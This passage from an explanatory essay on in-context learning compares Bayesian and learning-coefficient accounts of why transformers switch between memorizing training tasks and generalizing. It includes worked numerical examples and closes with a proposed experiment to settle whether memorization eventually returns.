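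Near a given solution, the weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum occupy a volume that shrinks roughly as ε<sup>λ</sup> as ε shrinks. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², the region has width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, λ is 1/4. If the loss does not depend on the weight, λ is 0. The coefficient therefore acts as a count of the weights that a solution has to set precisely.

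In Bayesian inference over the weights, the log-odds of M's region against G's region after n samples are approximately

n ΔL − (λ<sub>M</sub> − λ<sub>G</sub>) ln n

M again has a lower loss than G, by ΔL, and G has a lower complexity, but here the complexity penalty grows with the logarithm of n. Suppose ΔL is 0.01 and M's coefficient is 20 higher than G's.

| Samples (n) | Advantage of M in loss | Complexity penalty | Log-odds of M |
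|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | −128 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | −84 |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | 770 |

If the loss gap were half as large, M would take over at about 42,600 samples, slightly more than twice as late. In the model of Wurgaft and colleagues, the same change would quadruple the time at α = 0.5. The two formulas give the same order of events but different timing. Carroll and colleagues use theirs only for qualitative predictions, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference and the formula leaves out smaller terms that matter when n is low.

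It predicts three kinds of behaviour in regression. With few tasks, dMMSE (M in regression) should have both a lower loss and a lower coefficient than ridge, so training should lead straight to it. With an intermediate number, dMMSE should have a lower loss but a higher coefficient, so the network should approach ridge first. With many tasks, the loss gap should be so small, and dMMSE's coefficient so much higher, that the network stays near ridge throughout training.

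To estimate the coefficient, the researchers repeatedly moved a trained network's weights with a mixture of random noise, steps towards lower loss and a weak pull back to the starting point. The estimate is the average increase in loss multiplied by a constant. A larger increase means the solution depends on more precise weights.

The measurements supported part of the account. The loss gap shrank as K grew. The coefficient of networks that had learned dMMSE rose with K and passed that of ridge networks at about the number of tasks where transient generalization begins. The lower coefficient of dMMSE networks below that point also supports the idea that a very short list of tasks is simpler for a transformer than a general rule, which did not show up in classification when complexity was measured by file compression.

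Above 32 tasks, however, the coefficient stopped rising, even though a longer list of tasks should require more precise weights. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have learned only an incomplete version of dMMSE. Some estimates for networks trained on few tasks had also not fully settled when sampling ended. No network learned dMMSE at large K, so the researchers could not measure its complexity there, and the claim that it is much more complex at large K remains untested.

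They also tracked the coefficient within each run. For some intermediate values of K, it spiked around the time the network turned from ridge towards dMMSE, as expected if the new solution is more complex. For larger intermediate values, the spike was weak or absent. The coefficient was falling in all the networks around that time, which may have hidden the spike.

The formula does not explain why memorization comes first in grokking. If both solutions fit the training data equally well, ΔL is zero and the simpler one should win from the start. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms in the full theory could allow a shift from the more complex solution to the simpler one.

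### Occam's razor inside the context

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary training already favours simplicity in another sense. It shows that a network's total loss over a sequence equals the length of a prequential code, which encodes each item using predictions based only on the items before it. With two colours, for instance, G gives three reds in a row the probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so encoding them takes 1, 0.58 and 0.42 bits, or 2 bits in total. A network gets a short code by finding a good explanation after few items, and simple explanations usually take fewer items to find.

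Elmoznino and colleagues trained some transformers to predict new examples and others to predict examples that were already in the context. With short contexts, the transformers trained on new examples did better on unseen tasks, while the others tended to fit the noise. With long contexts, the two groups performed about equally well.

This argument considers the complexity of the explanation that the network infers from a single context, such as one regression line, while the other two accounts consider the complexity of what the network stores in its weights. The difference matters because M encodes sequences from seen tasks more briefly than G does, so the training loss alone does not favor learning G. Elmoznino and colleagues recognize that a full description would also have to include the learning method. They rely on training with many datasets to keep that method from memorizing any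 one of them, but they do not test how many are needed.

### What a close fit can show

A formula can match a network's outputs without describing the process that changes them. If two circuits compete and training strengthens whichever predicts better, the outputs will also shift from a mixture dominated by G to one dominated by M. The shift in outputs alone cannot distinguish this competition from a tradeoff between loss and complexity.

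Interventions provide a better test. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of one attention pattern in their networks trained on Markov chains, the number of chains needed for generalization roughly doubled. The intervention did not change the data, the ideal predictors or the predictors' compressed file sizes, so a model that measures complexity by file size could account for the shift only if its parameters were refitted afterwards.

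This does not directly refute the model of Wurgaft and colleagues, because their model has only two predictors and that threshold involves a choice between unigram retrieval and bigram inference. They also define the prior so that it can depend on how the network learns. But if every change in learning speed counts as a change in the prior, the prior has to be inferred from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

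The formula also cannot account for differences between runs with the same K and N, because it gives one mixing weight for each combination. Near some transitions, networks that differ only in their random seed split into memorizers and generalizers, so no single weight can describe them all.

The model is also not fully Bayesian, because it sets the weights on M and G during training and keeps them fixed while the network reads a sequence. A full application of Bayes' rule would update them after every item. In the earlier example with stored urns that are 20% and 80% red, a sequence of 60 reds and 40 blues is about 8,500 times more likely under G than under M. A starting weight of 99% on M would therefore fall to about 1%, and the network would switch to counting colours for the new urn. Networks that have memorized their tasks generally fail on new ones, so fixed weights may describe them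 better, but fixing the weights is an assumption about networks and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their fits cover only sequences from seen tasks and problems where two predictors account for most of the behaviour. They consider the simple link between program length and complexity in a transformer a crucial weakness, and they do not explain how gradient descent would carry out the trade-off. Their results give good support to the formula as a compact description of when these networks change, but weaker support to complexity as the cause.

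### Does memorization always return?

Both formulas imply that M is eventually favored over G for any finite number of tasks, because M always has a slightly lower training loss and the evidence for it keeps growing. In Wurgaft and colleagues' version, this requires α to be at most 1. If the excess loss fell faster than 1/n, the total evidence would level off, and a large enough penalty on M could prevent it from ever being favored.

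Raventós and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, because their networks above the task diversity threshold kept moving closer to ridge.

Wurgaft and colleagues reply that this distance is the wrong measure, since their networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks were getting closer to ridge but approaching dMMSE faster. They expect these networks to move away from ridge eventually, as their network trained on 64 tasks did.

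A made-up example shows how both observations can be true. Suppose the mean squared distance between ridge and dMMSE is 0.04. Early in training, a network's weight on dMMSE is 10% and its unrelated errors are 0.10, so its distance to ridge is 0.10 + 0.1² × 0.04, or about 0.100. Later, the weight on dMMSE has risen to 30% but the unrelated errors have fallen to 0.02, so the distance to ridge is 0.02 + 0.3² × 0.04, or about 0.024. The network is much closer to ridge even though it has started to memorize.

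A falling distance to ridge therefore cannot prove that generalization will last, but the reply does not prove that it will end. The small model of Raventós and colleagues had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so they too might expect a network trained on 512 tasks to memorize eventually. The two groups used different networks and noise levels, so it is hard to say which side of the threshold the 512-task network was on. Some of the curves of Wurgaft and colleagues also levelled off before reaching M, so a rising curve does not guarantee a complete switch.

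Carroll and colleagues' theory predicts a return to memorization that they did not observe. Their networks trained on 362 to 724 tasks still resembled ridge regression at the end of training, long after their performance on new tasks had peaked. They consider that the networks may have lacked capacity, training time or the ability to change, or that gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian formula. Raventós and colleagues called in-context learning "non-Bayesian", and Carroll and colleagues suggest that the term might instead fit the training process.

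Both formulas use the loss of the ideal M, but a network with limited capacity can switch only to a version of M that it can represent. As K grows, that version gets worse, until its training loss is no longer lower than G's. Carroll and colleagues agree that every network must have such a point, but they do not know whether it explains a threshold as low as theirs.

For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues put this point at about 7,000 chains, because the wait before memorization grew roughly as (7,000 − K)<sup>−2</sup>. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula can produce the same pattern. If the achievable loss gap shrinks linearly to zero at 7,000 chains, and the penalty changes little nearby, then N* grows as (7,000 − K)<sup>−1/(1−α)</sup>. The exponent is −2 when α = 0.5. The match is suggestive at most, because α = 0.5 is only an assumption for these networks and the limit of 7,000 is an extrapolation.

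The disagreement may therefore be narrower than it seems. A network might always memorize eventually if it can represent a good enough version of M, and keep generalizing if it cannot. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the time before memorization could approach infinity when M and G make nearly the same predictions.

Longer runs alone cannot settle the question, since a network that has not memorized yet might still do so later. A more direct test would be to train a network to imitate M's predictions and check whether its loss on the original training data falls below G's. If it does not, even after long training, the network probably lacks the capacity to memorize usefully. If it does, researchers could resume ordinary training from that point. If the network then returned to G, this would show that training favours the general rule despite its higher loss. If it continued to memorize,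 this would show that the earlier networks had failed to reach a lower-loss solution that they could represent.
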